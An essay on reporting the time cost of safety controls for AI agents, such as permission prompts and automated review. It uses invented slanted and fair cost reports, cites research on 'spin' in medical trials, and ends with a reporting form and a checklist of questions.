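> Permission prompts waste $3.3 million a year (*"waste" assumes that the prompts prevent nothing*). Our developers lose 25 minutes a day to them (*relies on 90 replies to a survey with leading questions, although logs exist*), the equivalent of almost 21 full-time engineers (*uses a vivid unit and gives no range*). The real loss is probably higher, because people need 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption (*impossible for someone who gets 30 prompts a day*). A randomized trial found that prompts may slow work by as much as 4.5% (*gives only the top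 of a range that includes zero*). Removing them would let us ship more (*compares prompts with having no control, an option the company isn't considering*).

The security manager who introduced the prompts could write this one:

> A typical permission prompt takes 4 seconds (*uses the median, which leaves out most of the total time*). That comes to $3 per developer per day (*uses a small unit, which hides the annual total*). Our logs show no lost work (*prompt logs don't record recovery time or abandoned tasks*). A randomized trial of 12,000 tasks found no significant slowdown (*treats a wide range of possible effects as proof of no effect*). In return, a person reviews every risky action (*assumes people who answer in seconds are reading carefully*). We see no reason to change a control that costs so little (*leaves out automated review, which on average takes less than a fifth of the time*).

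A fair report is less striking:

Answering permission prompts takes our 400 developers about 6,600 hours a year, worth $594,000 at $90 an hour. This estimate uses the mean time in our logs and excludes waiting, recovery and blocked work. A randomized trial comparing prompts with no prompts gave a cost of $950,000, with a 95% range from a saving of $950,000 to a cost of $2.85 million. That range is probably too narrow because it treats tasks by the same developer as independent. Ninety developers also gave us estimates averaging 25 minutes a day, but we have not used them because our question was leading. Automated review would take about 1,170 hours, worth $105,600, if each false block takes a minute. We have not measured that time, and the estimate excludes setup. On these figures, prompts cost $488,400 a year more than automated review. In a test by Anthropic, which sells the automated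 reviewer, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the reviewer stopped 89%. We have not tested either on our own systems. We recommend a one-month trial of automated review in a few randomly chosen teams, timing every false block that reaches a developer.

Medical researchers call the techniques in the slanted reports "spin". *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* uses a definition that covers such reporting "from whatever motive", so a writer can spin a result without meaning to mislead. One technique it lists is treating a statistically nonsignificant result as proof that two treatments are equivalent, as the security manager does with the trial. Another is shifting the focus from the main result to a more favorable secondary one.

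Spin is common even among trained researchers who named their main measure in advance. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Optimistic wording was the most common kind, appearing in 20 trials, and 11 of the 25 had more than one kind.

The security manager's 4 seconds could also be a sign of weak protection, since prompts take the least time when nobody reads them. Lijo imagines a similar case in which two analysts each get an AI-written brief containing two wrong figures. One checks it against the sources, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in 6. A study that measured only time would favor the analyst who let both errors through.

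### A one-page reporting form

Lijo ends with a ten-item checklist for studies of the time AI saves. Its items include naming the average used, timing people both with and without the tool, and looking for errors in the finished work. The form below adapts several of these items to AI safety controls and adds others.

| Item | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Decision | The choice this estimate will inform, and the result that would change it |
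| Author | Who made the estimate, and whether they gain from a high or low figure |
| Comparison | The control and the baseline, both as people actually use them |
| People | How many people deal with the control, including reviewers and administrators, and how many have switched it off |
| Events | The number per person per day, and the settings that affect it |
| Time per event | The mean, median and 95th percentile, and what starts and stops the clock |
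| Unmeasured parts | Each missing part of the cost, with a plausible range |
| Trial | The estimate and its range, the average used, what the company randomized, and whether the range allows for repeated tasks by the same person |
| Survey | The exact question, the response rate, and logged times for the same people |
| Total hours | The total with its range, and the loss for the worst-affected tenth of people |
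| Money | The hourly rate, what it includes, and the total |
| Protection | The share of dangerous actions stopped, who tested it, and whether people used the control as they do at work |
| Weakest assumption | The assumption most likely to change the decision, and the value at which it would |
| Plan | The date the team settled its measures, and any changes since |

### Questions to ask about someone else's estimate

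1. Does the time fit into a working day? At 23 minutes per prompt, the invented developers would need 11.5 hours a day for prompts alone.
2. Does the total use the mean? Using the median removed $330,000 a year.
3. Where did the minutes come from? The survey gave 50 seconds per prompt and the logs gave 9.
4. Who answered the survey, and what exactly did it ask? Only 90 of 400 developers replied, after a question about their most annoying prompt.
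5. What is the baseline? Prompts cost $594,000 a year compared with no control, but $488,400 compared with automated review.
6. Does the estimate include both ends of the range? The delivery manager quoted the 4.5% slowdown but not the possible saving.
7. How large a loss could "no significant slowdown" hide? In the invented trial, it could hide $2.85 million a year.
8. Did the analyst allow for several tasks by the same person? A correlation of 0.02 was enough to bring the survey's figure back within the range when the company randomized whole developers.
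9. What did the analyst leave out? The security manager treated work missing from a prompt log as work that nobody had lost.
10. Would the figure sound as large or as small in other units? "Almost 21 engineers" and "$3 per developer per day" describe the same prompts.
11. Do the time and the protection come from people behaving the same way? The security manager combined the speed of people who click through prompts with the protection of people who read them.
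12. Which untested assumption could reverse the result? The advantage of automated review disappears if a false block takes about 5.6 minutes, and the company hasn't timed one.
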